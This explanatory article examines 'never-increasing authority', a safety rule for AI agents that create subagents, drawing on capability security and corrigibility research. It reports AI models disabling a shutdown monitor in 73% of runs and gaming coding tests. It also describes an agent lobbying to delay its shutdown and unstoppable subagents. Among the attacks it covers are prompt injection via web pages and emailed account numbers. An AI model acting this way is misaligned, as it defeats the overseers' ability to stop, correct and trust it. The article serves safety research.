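# Never-increasing authority as a safety property for AI agents that create subagents

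## What the rule says and the concepts it uses

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a large language model, that works on a task by taking actions such as reading files, searching the web, running code and sending messages. Many agents can also start other agents, called subagents, and give them part of the work. Never-increasing authority is a proposed safety rule that no agent may give a subagent more authority than it has itself. Under a stricter version, the subagent must receive less. The idea comes from access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which resource. It also matters to AI safety researchers because a person who can stop or correct one agent may lose that ability once the agent has created others.

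An agent that creates another agent is the parent, and the agent it creates is the subagent. The root is the first agent in the tree and acts directly for a human. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as a series of decisions that assign tasks and also transfer authority and responsibility. Each transfer of authority is a grant, and the grants that lead from the human through the root to a subagent form that subagent's delegation chain.

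### One parent and one subagent

Suppose an employee asks an agent to find out why customers are leaving and to write to some of them. The agent may read the customer files, read the web and send mail. It has a budget of $100, 60 minutes to finish, and a spawn depth of 3, so up to three generations of agents may exist below it. Five minutes in, it creates a subagent to look up what competitors charge.

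| | Parent | Subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | read customer files, read the web, send mail | read the web |
| Budget | $100 | $20 |
| Time | 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Spawn depth | 3 | 2 |

### Permission, authority and power

A permission is an action on a resource that the system lets an agent perform directly. The subagent has one permission, to fetch web pages, so any attempt it makes to open a customer file fails. An agent's authority is every effect it can cause through its permissions, including effects it can cause by asking other agents or programs to act.

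Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), explain the difference between permission and authority with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has the authority to read the file but not the permission. The same thing can happen in the example. The subagent asks which price plan a certain customer is on, so that it can find a comparable one, and the parent looks it up and replies. The subagent has now read part of a customer file, although nobody has changed a permission.

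In *Permity*, a thread Nicol opened in 2026 on a security mailing list, Alan Karp gave a more familiar case. Only the administrator and the web server have permission to read the file that holds a site's home page, yet anyone who requests the page sees its contents. Someone who looked only at permissions would wrongly conclude that the file was a safe place for secrets. Karp added that a program's authority changes when a program it calls starts to behave differently, even if the caller's permissions stay the same.

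This makes authority hard to measure, so Miller and Shapiro work with bounds instead. The cautious bound depends only on whether some path of permissions leads from the agent to the resource, regardless of behaviour. If there is no path, the agent has no authority over the resource; if there is one, it may have some. The web-only subagent can send messages to its parent, which can read files and send mail, so the subagent may have authority over both files and mail. Knowing how the parent behaves gives a tighter bound. If the parent accepts only a table of prices and never answers questions, the subagent can't reach the customer files, though its prices may still appear in an email. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and their bounds, using a small model programming language.

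Power is how well an agent could achieve a wide range of goals from its situation. It depends on authority, skill and position. Suppose the parent runs on a small model and the subagent on a much stronger one. If both may read the web, that access gives them the same authority, but the stronger model will get more out of it. It may also write summaries so persuasive that the parent does whatever they recommend. Comparing their grants would not reveal either advantage. *Low impact agency* (2023) reviews a related failure, in which a penalty on an agent for increasing its own ability stops working once the agent can build a more capable subagent.

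### The rule in symbols

Write A(x) for the authority of agent x, taken as a set of effects, and let c be a subagent that p created. The rule is

A(c) ⊆ A(p),

which allows the two to be equal. The strict version is A(c) ⊊ A(p): p can bring about everything that c can, and at least one thing that c cannot.

Money, time and depth are quantities, so practical designs compare grants one dimension at a time. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, require four things of a child grant:

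- its permissions are a subset of the parent's;
- its scope, meaning the data or cases it covers, is a subset of the parent's;
- its budget is no larger than what the parent has left;
- it expires no later than the parent's grant.

The web-only subagent passes. If the parent created a subagent at minute 50 of its 60 and gave it 20 minutes, the subagent would outlast the parent by ten minutes despite its shorter allowance, so the comparison has to use end times. Several subagents can share a deadline, but they cannot all spend the same money. Five of them with $20 each use up the $100, so Sharma and Shah require that the budgets of subagents running at once add up to no more than the parent has left. Permission to read one customer's case is plainly narrower in scope than permission to read all support records, but a program needs a definition of "narrower" to check this, and Sharma and Shah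 leave that definition to the people who implement their design.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) is an example of the strict version. It compares purpose, data labels, operations, the destinations to which output may go, and depth. The first four may stay the same while depth must fall, so a child that inherits everything else still counts as strictly below its parent. (How much safety such a small reduction buys is a separate question.)

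Designs also differ in how they treat a request for more authority than the parent has. In *SentinelAgent* (2026), a service checks that the child's scope is a subset of the parent's before it signs the child's credential. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the infrastructure computes the child's scope as the overlap between the parent's scope and the scope of the child's role. If the standard role for a researcher included access to the web and the company calendar, the parent in the example would get a researcher with access only to the web.

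All these checks compare what the grants contain, but the rule compares authority, and the two comparisons can give different results. A subagent that can get its parent to look up any file and send any mail has a much smaller grant than the parent but, in effect, much the same authority. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) considers the opposite case, in which a payment gateway moves money for a user who has no banking permissions. The gateway has permissions that the user lacks, but the paper treats the payment as legitimate because the user was entitled to cause it.

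No standard text states the rule under the name "never-increasing authority". *SentinelAgent* calls it "authority monotonic narrowing", Sharma and Shah call it "authority monotonicity", and *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) calls it "capability attenuation". In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that carries the right to use an object, and attenuation means narrowing a grant before passing it on. The capability model goes back to 1966, but its use for AI agents is recent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes narrowing at each step as a design intuition shared by a small number of early sources, but does not call it a consensus.

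### At creation or at every later moment

The condition can apply once, when the parent grants the subagent its authority, or for as long as the subagent exists. Let A_t(x) be the authority of agent x at time t, and suppose parent p creates subagent c at time s. The creation-only rule is A_s(c) ⊆ A_s(p). The continuous rule is A_t(c) ⊆ A_t(p) for every t from s onwards.

At minute 10, the employee notices something odd and takes away the parent's web access. Under the creation-only rule, the subagent keeps reading the web until its time runs out at minute 25. Under the continuous rule, the subagent and any agents it has created also lose web access. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) places its subset check at delegation, so that check alone would not detect the parent's later loss of access.

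*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) studies a worse case, in which an attacker takes over an agent near the top of a chain after it has delegated, and the agents below it still hold valid credentials. The paper separates D, the most that a subagent's chain of grants allows, from E(t), what the subagent may exercise at time t, and requires that E(t) ⊆ D. That condition does not by itself tie a subagent to the current state of its parent, so a policy checks the security state of the relevant ancestors each time the subagent makes a request. The policy may restrict the request or allow it, and by default it refuses if information it needs is missing. This is more flexible than the continuous rule but weaker, because a parent's loss of authority reaches the subagent only where the policy provides for it.

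A revocation also takes time to reach the agents it affects. In the worst case in *SentinelAgent*, an agent runs for one full checking interval before it detects the revocation, so the damage is at most the length of the interval multiplied by the agent's rate of work. With a 30-second interval, a subagent that fetches two pages a second could fetch 60 more. Sharma and Shah propose writing the longest tolerable delay into each grant and using short-lived grants for high-risk actions. An implementation can therefore realistically offer the continuous rule only up to a stated delay.

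### Why no descendant can exceed the root

Take a chain of agents a₀, a₁, …, aₙ in which a₀ is the root and each agent created the next. We can show by induction that A(aₙ) ⊆ A(a₀). The case n = 0 is trivial. Suppose A(aₖ) ⊆ A(a₀) for some k < n. The rule gives A(aₖ₊₁) ⊆ A(aₖ), and a subset of a subset is a subset, so A(aₖ₊₁) ⊆ A(a₀). *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* contains the same proof, in one line, for packages of instructions and code that agents install and that can call one another.

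Under the continuous rule, the argument holds at every moment. The creation-only rule gives a weaker guarantee. Descendants stay within the authority the root held when it made the first grant in the chain, provided that no agent in the chain gained authority afterwards.

The bound limits the damage when something goes wrong low in the tree. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* points out that an attacker who compromises one agent can do only what the chain of grants down to that agent allows. If a malicious web page hijacks the web-only subagent, the attacker gets web access and $20, but cannot create another agent that is allowed to open the customer files.

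The proof assumes that authority comes only from parents, but real programs have other sources. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* follows the 1966 model in listing four ways a program can obtain a capability: holding it from the start, creating the object it gives access to, receiving it from the program's own creator, or receiving it from a third party that already holds it. The paper also rules out ambient authority, which is access a program has only because of where it runs.

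The third-party route alone can break the rule. Suppose the parent has a second subagent that may send mail, and that subagent passes its mail access to an agent below the web-only subagent. The recipient now has more authority than its own parent, but not more than the root, because the mail access came from the root. If the recipient finds a working password on a web page, it can exceed the root too. A subagent can also legitimately need more authority than its parent has. For these cases, Sharma and Shah propose a new grant from an independent authority, which the system does not present as coming from the parent. The induction does not cover an agent that gets authority from both sources.

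### The link to corrigibility

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not work against them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out what this involves. A corrigible agent at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not try to manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures or report them, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct the system even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. They then considered a simplified agent with a shutdown button. The agent maximises a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, and they asked that this function meet five desiderata:

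1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives no incentive to press the button itself or to cause the press.
4. It gives an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise the agent pursues its ordinary goal.

The fourth is the reason a rule about delegation comes up in corrigibility research. Nayebi (2025) calls it "corrigible progeny" in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. It does not follow from the first, because an AI whose goal is to do one job and then turn itself off has no reason to make its subagents turn off too, as *The subagent problem is really hard* observes. In Carey and Everitt's (2023) model of shutdown, in *Human Control*, the system has shut down only when any subagents have stopped too. The model treats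 the agent's decision to obey as a separate variable from the shutdown itself, because an agent may have created subagents earlier that it can no longer stop.

In 2023, Carey and Everitt found that no existing algorithm satisfied all the criteria of the 2015 paper. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still reported little progress on goals that are both useful and corrigible. The same year, Nayebi presented a framework intended to meet all five criteria, including for agents that create other agents. It includes a bound on the probability of failure when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly.

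Never-increasing authority therefore joins two literatures by limiting how much a subagent may do, which the five desiderata do not. The subset condition does not require a subagent to obey anyone, but the continuous rule extends a parent's shutdown to its subagents if shutdown is treated as the loss of all authority, so that A_t(p) is empty. Then A_t(c) ⊆ A_t(p) leaves the subagent with no authority, and by the induction the same holds for every agent below it. If the employee stops the parent at minute 10, the web-only subagent also stops, after any revocation delay. The creation-only rule would let it run until minute 25, and it could create agents of its own in that time. Even the continuous rule depends on the system that enforces the grants, and it does not change the agents' incentives. A parent with a reason to keep running could still try to talk the employee out of pressing the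 button. The second desideratum is meant to prevent this, but the subset condition does not address it.

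## The case from computer security for authority that only shrinks

The object-capability model is a set of rules for how programs get access to one another. A new program cannot start with more access than its creator, so the subset condition follows from the rules themselves and needs no separate policy. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described the underlying ideas in 1966. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006), set out the version that later work builds on.

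An object in this model is a piece of code and a collection of references to other objects. A reference identifies an object and lets its holder send that object messages, which can carry further references. Objects can affect one another only through these messages. The model therefore rules out forged references, direct access to another object's private data, and global variables that any program can change.

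### How an object gets a reference

The four ways of obtaining a capability listed earlier have names in this model. An object may already hold a reference when the analysis begins (initial conditions), create the object the reference points to (parenthood), receive the reference from its own creator (endowment), or receive it in a message from a third object that already holds references to both (introduction).

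When a parent p creates a subagent c, c starts with only the references that p endows it with. It has none from initial conditions, because it did not exist when the analysis began, and none from creating anything itself, because it has not run yet. No third party can send it a reference in a message, because only p has a reference to c. Since p can endow c only with references that p holds, R(c) ⊆ R(p) at creation, where R(x) is the set of references that x holds.

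Object-capability systems have no user accounts or roles, so an object reacts to a message the same way whoever sent it. Anything the subagent c can cause by sending a message, its parent p could cause by sending the same message, so c's authority is also contained in p's at creation, A(c) ⊆ A(p). The subagent may use those messages better than its parent would, which would give it more power but not more authority.

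A parent often starts code that it does not understand, and with a language model it has little choice. Miller therefore calls for "loader isolation", meaning that whatever turns code into a running object must give that object only the references its creator lists. Java lacks this property because code can use certain built-in names to reach resources that the creator never supplied. A subagent also lacks it if it starts on a machine where an environment variable holds a payment key, because it can then make payments even if the parent did not grant it that authority.

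### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

The payment key is a case of ambient authority, which can also come from the user account a program runs under. Miller and Shapiro explain the alternative by comparing two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two file names, which it looks up with the user's access. The user could have typed any names, so `cp` has to run with access to every file the user can reach. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files first and passes `cat` the open connections, which are all it needs.

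The second command comes close to the principle of least authority, under which each program gets only the access its task requires. Solitaire needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a file, but on an ordinary desktop it can also search the user's email and sell what it finds. Least authority is stricter than the subset condition, which a parent could satisfy by giving every subagent all of its own access.

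Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* makes the classic argument against ambient authority with a story he calls "nearly true". In the late 1970s Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded statistics in a file in that directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file there. The billing records were also in SYSX. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the billing records were lost.

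It is hard to say what check the compiler should have made. It could not refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to name such files. Refusing every file in SYSX could have blocked legitimate uses, and refusing only the billing file would have left other sensitive files there unprotected. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities. Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority and no way to keep them separate. With capabilities, the user would pass a reference to the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate reference to the statistics file. A user without access to the billing file could not pass a reference to it.

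An agent that reads mail from strangers and can issue refunds is in much the same position as the compiler. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three agent frameworks and found that none checks by default whether the agent may use the particular values in a call, such as the account to pay. An attacker can then email the agent an account number, and the agent can use its own access to pay that account. When authority is tied to a program's identity, anyone who can influence the program's input can use that authority.

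Some recent designs replace that identity with specific capabilities. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) proposes *CapScope*, a design for coding agents in which the harness (the ordinary program that runs the model's tool calls) holds the capabilities and the model never does. Each capability pairs a kind of effect, such as writing a file, with a test on the arguments, such as whether the path lies inside a given directory. *LACUNA* (2026) applies the idea to code that a model writes to fill a gap in a larger program. That code can use only the capabilities available at that point in the program, and the type system prevents it from passing any of them outside the gap.

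### The result for chains of skills

If each agent's authority is a subset of its creator's at creation, the same holds along a whole chain, by the induction already given. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* states this result as a proposition called transitive attenuation. If no child skill declares more capabilities than the skill that delegates to it, the declared sets never grow along a chain. A capability here is a type of resource with a level of access (none, read, write or admin), so a skill with write access to the file system may pass on read access but not admin access.

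The proof covers only what skills declare, however, and a malicious skill can do things it didn't declare. A separate theorem narrows this gap by showing that if the paper's analysis of a skill's code finds no violations, no operation in that code needs more authority than the skill declared. Skills that build commands while they run may need further checks. The corresponding guarantee for running skills assumes a sandbox that checks every action, which the first version of the tool does not include. The levels are also too coarse to distinguish read access to a price list from read access to the payroll, since both count as read access to the file system.

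Authority that only shrinks is valuable when the sandbox works. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* gives the example of a document-analysis agent that tries to write to the user's mailbox. The attempt fails because the delegation never included the mailbox, whether an attacker has taken over the agent or someone has misconfigured it. Nobody has to detect the attack or predict how the model will behave.

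Models are easy to misdirect. In one test in *DelegateGuard*, malicious instructions in the agents' input led two open models to propose the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 trials. A monitor outside the model blocked all of those actions. The monitor can guarantee this only if every action that moves data goes through it, and it cannot correct a first grant that was too broad.

### Fewer permissions and more authority

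According to this argument, a compromised subagent can do no more than its grant allows. This is true of its permissions, but whether it is true of its authority depends on how other programs respond to the subagent.

*Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (Koepe, 2019) gives an example with four objects. Object *a* stores a number. Object *b* holds a reference to *a* and adds one to the number when called. Object *d* holds a reference only to *b* and calls it, so *d* can change *a* without any permission on it. Object *c* holds a reference to *a*, but its code never uses that reference, so *c* has permission without authority. The formal definition that Koepe takes from Drossopoulou and colleagues covers both cases because it compares states. Roughly, a program has authority over an object if some call it can make, with the references it holds, changes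 that object.

Object *c* also shows that the subset rule depends on what "can" means. Suppose *c* created a subagent and gave it the reference to *a*, and the subagent used it. The subagent would cause an effect that *c*'s code never causes, although it holds nothing that *c* lacks. The rule still holds if what *c* "can" do includes everything it could do with its references under any code. That seems the right standard for a language model anyway, since nobody can list in advance what it will do.

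Suppose the employee's agent and its web-only subagent may also add rows to a shared price sheet. Every night a billing program reads the sheet and lowers any price that a competitor undercuts. The subagent has no permission on the billing system, but it can change what customers pay by copying a false competitor price from a web page into the sheet. The parent could do the same, so the subagent's authority is still a subset of the parent's, but anyone who read the subagent's grant would think it could change only a spreadsheet.

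A small change breaks the relation itself. Let the billing program accept rows only from agents with the role "price researcher", which the subagent has and the parent lacks. The subagent still has fewer permissions than its parent, but it can now cause an effect that the parent cannot. The argument from the object-capability model fails here because the billing program reacts to who sent the row. (The parent could tell the subagent what to enter, and an obedient subagent would do it. But a hijacked subagent may not obey, and the rule exists largely for that case.)

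Capabilities would not have stopped the false price either. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities block attacks like the one on the compiler, in which the attacker chooses the file, but not attacks in which the deputy writes to a place of its own and the attacker controls only the value. The paper counts a program as free of such attacks if, for every protected location, the attacker either cannot affect what ends up there or could have written it directly. The billing program meets neither condition. In the small language they study, tracking every influence on every value stops all these attacks, but with more runtime overhead. Their final definition exempts influence that the programmer has endorsed, and a company that wants automatic price matching might well endorse the influence that let the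 false price in.

Research on processors that enforce capabilities ran into a similar problem. Under capability monotonicity, the authority within a program's reach cannot grow while the program runs, which sounds much like the never-increasing rule for agents. *Formalizing, Verifying and Applying ISA Security Guarantees as Universal Contracts* (2023) reports that earlier work found this property insufficient once object capabilities are present. Some capabilities give access to other software, and what they allow depends on what that software does, so counting capabilities is not enough to determine a program's authority. The paper instead uses capability safety, which limits what arbitrary untrusted code can do with the values it starts with.

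Miller compares the cautious and tighter bounds on authority described earlier with other measures. A measure is safe if the program can never get any access that the measure leaves out, either directly or through others.

| What one computes | Difficulty | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Current permissions | trivial | no |
| Authority, if every program might do anything its connections allow | easy | yes |
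| Authority, given the known behaviour of some programs | moderate | yes |
| The authority a program will actually gain | intractable | yes |

(The second row is easy in the object-capability model, though it is possible to design permission rules for which no program could compute such a bound.)

The usefulness of never-increasing authority depends largely on the choice of row. Applied to current permissions, the rule is easy to check but misses the billing program. Under the second row, a parent and a subagent that can exchange messages have equal authority, because in the worst case each passes the other everything it has. The rule then always holds, so we learn nothing about the subagent that we did not already know about the parent. Only the third row is practical, safe, and able to show that a subagent has less authority than its parent, but it requires someone to know how the programs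 around the subagent behave. This is hard to know for a language model but can be easy for a short program with fixed rules.

### Introduction by a third party

The example of the passed-on mail access showed that an introduction can break the subset relation within a tree of agents. An agent outside the tree can break it too. Suppose the parent gives the web-only subagent a reference to a translation agent in another department, so that the subagent can read foreign price lists. The translation agent also has access to the payroll records, and it attaches its reference to those records when it sends back a translation. The subagent can now read payroll records that its parent cannot, although every step followed the rules of the model.

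The damage is still limited because the translation agent could not give away more authority than it had. Koepe cites a result by Maffeis and colleagues that, in a capability-safe language, any change in an object's authority stays within the authority of the object that caused it. The parent could also have asked the translation agent for the same reference, so the worst-case bound on the subagent's authority is still no larger than its parent's. Even so, an employee who thought the subagent could read only web pages would have underestimated its access.

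One remedy is to check transfers. The capability system in the proof by Rajani and colleagues checks every value a program computes, and halts the program if the value is a reference that allows writing to something above the program's ceiling. They say Firefox does a version of this between web domains. *DelegateGuard* ties each capability to a named holder, so the payroll reference would fail when the subagent tried to use it. It also labels data and checks the labels when agents send messages, which matters because the translation agent could have sent the text of the payroll records instead of a reference to them. With these checks, the limit on a subagent's authority continues to hold after the subagent is created, but the system has to keep track of identities again.

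The parent can also route the subagent's messages through a program of its own. A caretaker is a small object that forwards messages to a target until its owner switches it off. A membrane does the same for every reference that passes through it in either direction. If the parent had put a membrane between the subagent and the translation agent, the payroll reference would have arrived inside a forwarder that the parent could switch off. A stricter forwarder could let only text through.

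Miller uses the caretaker to answer researchers who had argued that capability systems cannot revoke access. They were right about permissions, since the program that received the forwarder never loses its reference to it. But the program loses its authority once the owner switches the forwarder off. Looking only at permissions can also hide a danger, because a security officer who lists every program with permission to reach a resource will miss those that reach it through forwarders.

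### What confinement requires

Confinement is the problem of running an untrusted program on private data so that the program cannot pass the data on. Miller compares it to buying a pocket calculator from an untrusted manufacturer. The calculator may give wrong answers, but it has no wires, so it cannot send the customer's figures to anyone. In software, references take the place of wires. The manufacturer supplies only code, and the customer starts the program and supplies every reference it has. If the manufacturer supplied a program that was already running, the customer could not know what other references it held or remove them. Miller credits Shapiro and Weber with the first formal proof that a system of this kind, the EROS operating system, achieves confinement.

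This suggests three conditions under which the bound on a subagent lasts beyond its creation:

1. The parent starts the subagent fresh and supplies all its references.
2. Every reference leads either to plain data or to a program that the parent can rely on not to pass on further references.
3. Nobody other than the parent can send the subagent messages, except through such programs.

After creation, the subagent can gain references only by creating objects or by introduction, in which another program passes it a reference. The objects it creates start with no references beyond its own. Only the parent can introduce it to anything, because the other programs that could do so pass on no references, and the parent can give only references it holds. So every reference the subagent holds to an existing resource came from its parent.

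The web-only subagent does not meet these conditions, because the web connects it to machines that nobody in the company controls. Even reading a page can send information out. If the subagent has learned a customer's name, it can put the name in the address of a page it requests, and the site's owner can find it in the server's log. *DelegateGuard* proves more generally that a monitor ignoring the content and quantity of data cannot prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can see. Confining the subagent would require another program to fetch pages from a fixed list, give the subagent their text, and accept only a table of prices in return. Miller builds a similar channel, a "data diode", which carries whole numbers in one direction and no references. With a fixed list, however, the subagent could no longer follow promising links to other pages.

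Agents that communicate in text can also gain authority from the text they read. On a single object-capability platform, references are distinct from data, so a program cannot turn a string of characters into access. Between machines, permission travels as bits, and anyone who knows the bits can usually use it. Miller concedes that mutually distrustful machines cannot have a channel that carries bits but never permissions. An agent that logs in to web services with secret keys has the same problem, so a working key on a web page amounts to an introduction by a stranger. A confined subagent could read the key but would have no connection on which to use it. It could try to send the key to its parent, which is a good reason for the parent to accept only prices.

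## The case from corrigibility research that being stoppable matters more than being weaker

The never-increasing rule limits what a subagent may do, but corrigibility researchers focus first on whether the subagent will stop when told to. They argue that a subagent must itself accept correction and shutdown, however weak or strong it is. Several have tried to design agents that have a reason to create only such subagents.

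### The second assembly line

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulated an agent that runs a car factory. In each time step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 point each. After step 6, people decide they no longer want petrol cars and press a button, and from then on the agent loses 2 points for each new petrol car. The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

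An agent that simply maximises its points lobbies for a later press. Holtman removes this incentive with a correction, which the agent receives once, at the moment of the press:

f = V_N − V_S.

Here V_N is the total the agent could expect from that moment if the old scoring continued, and V_S is the total it can expect under the new scoring. Since the agent then receives V_S, its total is V_S + (V_N − V_S) = V_N, the same as if nobody had pressed the button, so it gains nothing by changing when the button is pressed.

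Holtman then let the agent build a second assembly line, run by a subagent, that makes only petrol cars. The subagent comes in two versions that cost the same. One stops when the main agent sends it a signal, while the other cannot process the signal and makes petrol cars whatever happens.

| Main agent | Line it builds | Lobbies for a later press? |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | stoppable | yes |
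| Full correction | indifferent between the two | no |
| Full correction and a penalty for a bad outcome after the press | stoppable | no |
| 90% of the correction | stoppable | a little |

The uncorrected agent builds the stoppable line because an unstoppable one would lose it 20 points in every step after the press. It sends the stop signal just before the press, since the signal takes a step to arrive. The full correction makes the agent accept the button, but it also removes the agent's incentive to make the subagent stoppable, because it cancels everything that happens after the press, including the losses from a subagent that nobody can stop.

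The third design deducts 10,000 points for any step in which V_S is below 5. With an unstoppable line, the factory would earn at most 10 points a step from electric cars and lose 20 from petrol cars, so V_S would be negative and the penalty would apply. The fourth design works because the agent's total after the press becomes 0.9V_N + 0.1V_S, which counts a tenth of those losses. But V_S is smaller than V_N, so the agent again gains slightly from a delay.

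None of the four designs gives the agent a reason to make a subagent stoppable if the new scoring ignores what the subagent produces. In Holtman's example, the subagent is a production line that makes only petrol engines, and the new scoring counts only finished cars. A penalty for creating any unstoppable subagent would need definitions of "subagent" and "stopped" with few loopholes, which are hard to write. Suppose the agent subsidises a hobby club whose members build engines for fun. It can withdraw the money after the button is pressed, but it's unclear whether it should also disband the club.

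Holtman says the third design meets all five desiderata of the 2015 corrigibility paper. For the fourth, on subagents, the claim depends on the expectation that an advanced agent will usually be unsure what it will need later and will therefore prefer subagents it can stop and redirect. That seems plausible, but it gives control to the parent agent, and the human has control only if the parent passes the command on.

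### Paying the parent to create corrigible subagents

*Corrigibility Transformation* instead rewrites the agent's goal. It treats shutdown as one kind of goal update and splits each action into a base action, such as fetching a page, and a choice to accept or reject any update that arrives. Let Q(s, a₀) be the total reward that the original goal predicts for base action a in state s if the agent rejects updates. The new goal pays

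R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ·1[i = 1],

where i is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it rejects them, and δ is a small bonus for accepting. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses, and it gives later rewards no weight.

Suppose the direct route to a target is worth 10 under the original goal when the agent rejects updates, and a detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 9. The new goal assigns 10 + δ to taking the direct route and accepting shutdown, which is more than it assigns to any other choice. The detour has no advantage because the agent is already rewarded as if it had rejected the update.

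The recursive version covers subagents. It lets the agent reject updates to all its descendants too, so that in the hypothetical case used to calculate the reward, a corrigible subagent is as useful as an incorrigible one. It also penalises every action in a set called A_NRC, which contains the actions that create agents that are not recursively corrigible. (A goal is recursively corrigible if it is corrigible and gives an incentive to create only agents whose goals are recursively corrigible too.) The construction has two steps:

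R_P(s, a) = Q(s, a) − δ_P·1[a ∈ A_NRC]

R_RC(s, aᵢ) = Q_P(s, a₀) + δ·1[i = 1]

Q_P is the value of an action under the penalised goal. The penalty δ_P must exceed the difference between the highest and lowest values of Q. If Q runs from 0 to 100, a penalty of 101 gives the best action in the set a score of −1, which is lower than the score of any action outside the set.

*Corrigibility Transformation* proves that the resulting goal is recursively corrigible and loses no performance before an update arrives. But the proof measures performance by the penalised goal, so it does not count anything the agent loses by avoiding the penalised actions.

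It also assumes that someone knows which actions belong in A_NRC. As a short-term approximation, the paper suggests actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would miss the usual way of creating a subagent today, which is to write a prompt without training anything, as the employee's agent did to create its price researcher. To fill in the set properly, the designer would have to know which prompts produce corrigible agents, but Nayebi proved that no program can decide for every agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility.

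In one of the paper's experiments, three language models received coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected a plan to do so. When the prompt told them they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of runs. With the transformed goal in the prompt, the rate fell to 1%. They still cheated in about 92% of runs, so they accepted shutdown without behaving any better on the task. None of the paper's experiments involved subagents.

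### Nayebi's ordered utilities

Nayebi gives the agent five separate utilities, which he calls heads:

1. Deference rewards the agent for waiting for human approval before it acts.
2. Switch access penalises any change in the chance that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. Truthfulness rewards the agent only if everything it says is true.
4. Low impact penalises changes in how well a range of other goals could be met.
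5. Task utility measures ordinary usefulness and has a fixed maximum size, B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅, spaced far enough apart that no gain lower on the list can outweigh a violation higher up. For example, with weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 and a task utility between −1 and 1, a lie moves truthfulness from +1 to −1 and lowers the sum by 12 points. It could add at most 5 points from low impact and 2 from the task.

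Theorem 3 extends this to agents that act over T rounds and can create subagents. It defines the act of creating a subagent so that the subagent inherits all five utilities. Corrigible subagents are therefore largely a premise of the theorem, and the engineering problem of copying values reliably remains. For an agent with these utilities, the theorem bounds the probability that in any round it acts without approval, switches itself off unasked, lies or takes an irreversible step:

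P(failure) ≤ ε · C · (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1)).

Here ε combines the errors in the learned utilities and in the agent's planning, and C grows as the safety margins between the weights shrink. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now.

The theorem applies only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, and an agent that cares so little about the next round can hardly plan. The limit follows from the requirement that each safety margin exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. One of the margins is at most α₄, and M is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. So α₄ must exceed 8α₄γ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ < 1/9. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps as γ approaches 1, but no choice of weights can raise the limit above 1/9, because larger weights also increase M.

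With γ below 1/9, the sum in the bound exceeds 400 million after ten rounds, so the bound is informative only if the errors are smaller than the margins by at least that factor. The theorem also guarantees that the human benefits overall, but only if there are no errors and every safe history gives the maximum task utility.

A subagent that inherits the deference utility waits for a person to approve each action, which would greatly slow a price researcher that could otherwise fetch two pages a second. If the subagent runs on a weaker model than its parent, it will probably make larger errors, so in this framework its safety guarantee will be worse than its parent's.

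### Weak but unstoppable, strong but stoppable

Both versions of Holtman's second line can do less than the main agent, which can build either kind of car and also lobby. At creation, both satisfy even the strict version of the never-increasing rule. Only one stops on command, so satisfying the rule does not make a subagent stoppable.

Conversely, suppose an independent authority gives the employee's agent a subagent that can issue refunds, which the agent itself cannot do. The subagent breaks the subset condition, but it may still stop as soon as the employee tells it to. The reward R_RC also has no term for an agent's strength, so in principle a very strong subagent could have a recursively corrigible goal.

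The refund example works only if the subagent accepts stop orders from the parent but no other instructions. If it did whatever the parent asked, the parent could cause refunds through it, and the subagent's authority to issue them would no longer exceed the parent's. The assembly line is a counterexample to the creation-only rule and to an unenforced continuous rule, but not to an enforced one, which would cut off the line's power and parts once the main agent shut down. The line would then stop even though it ignores the signal.

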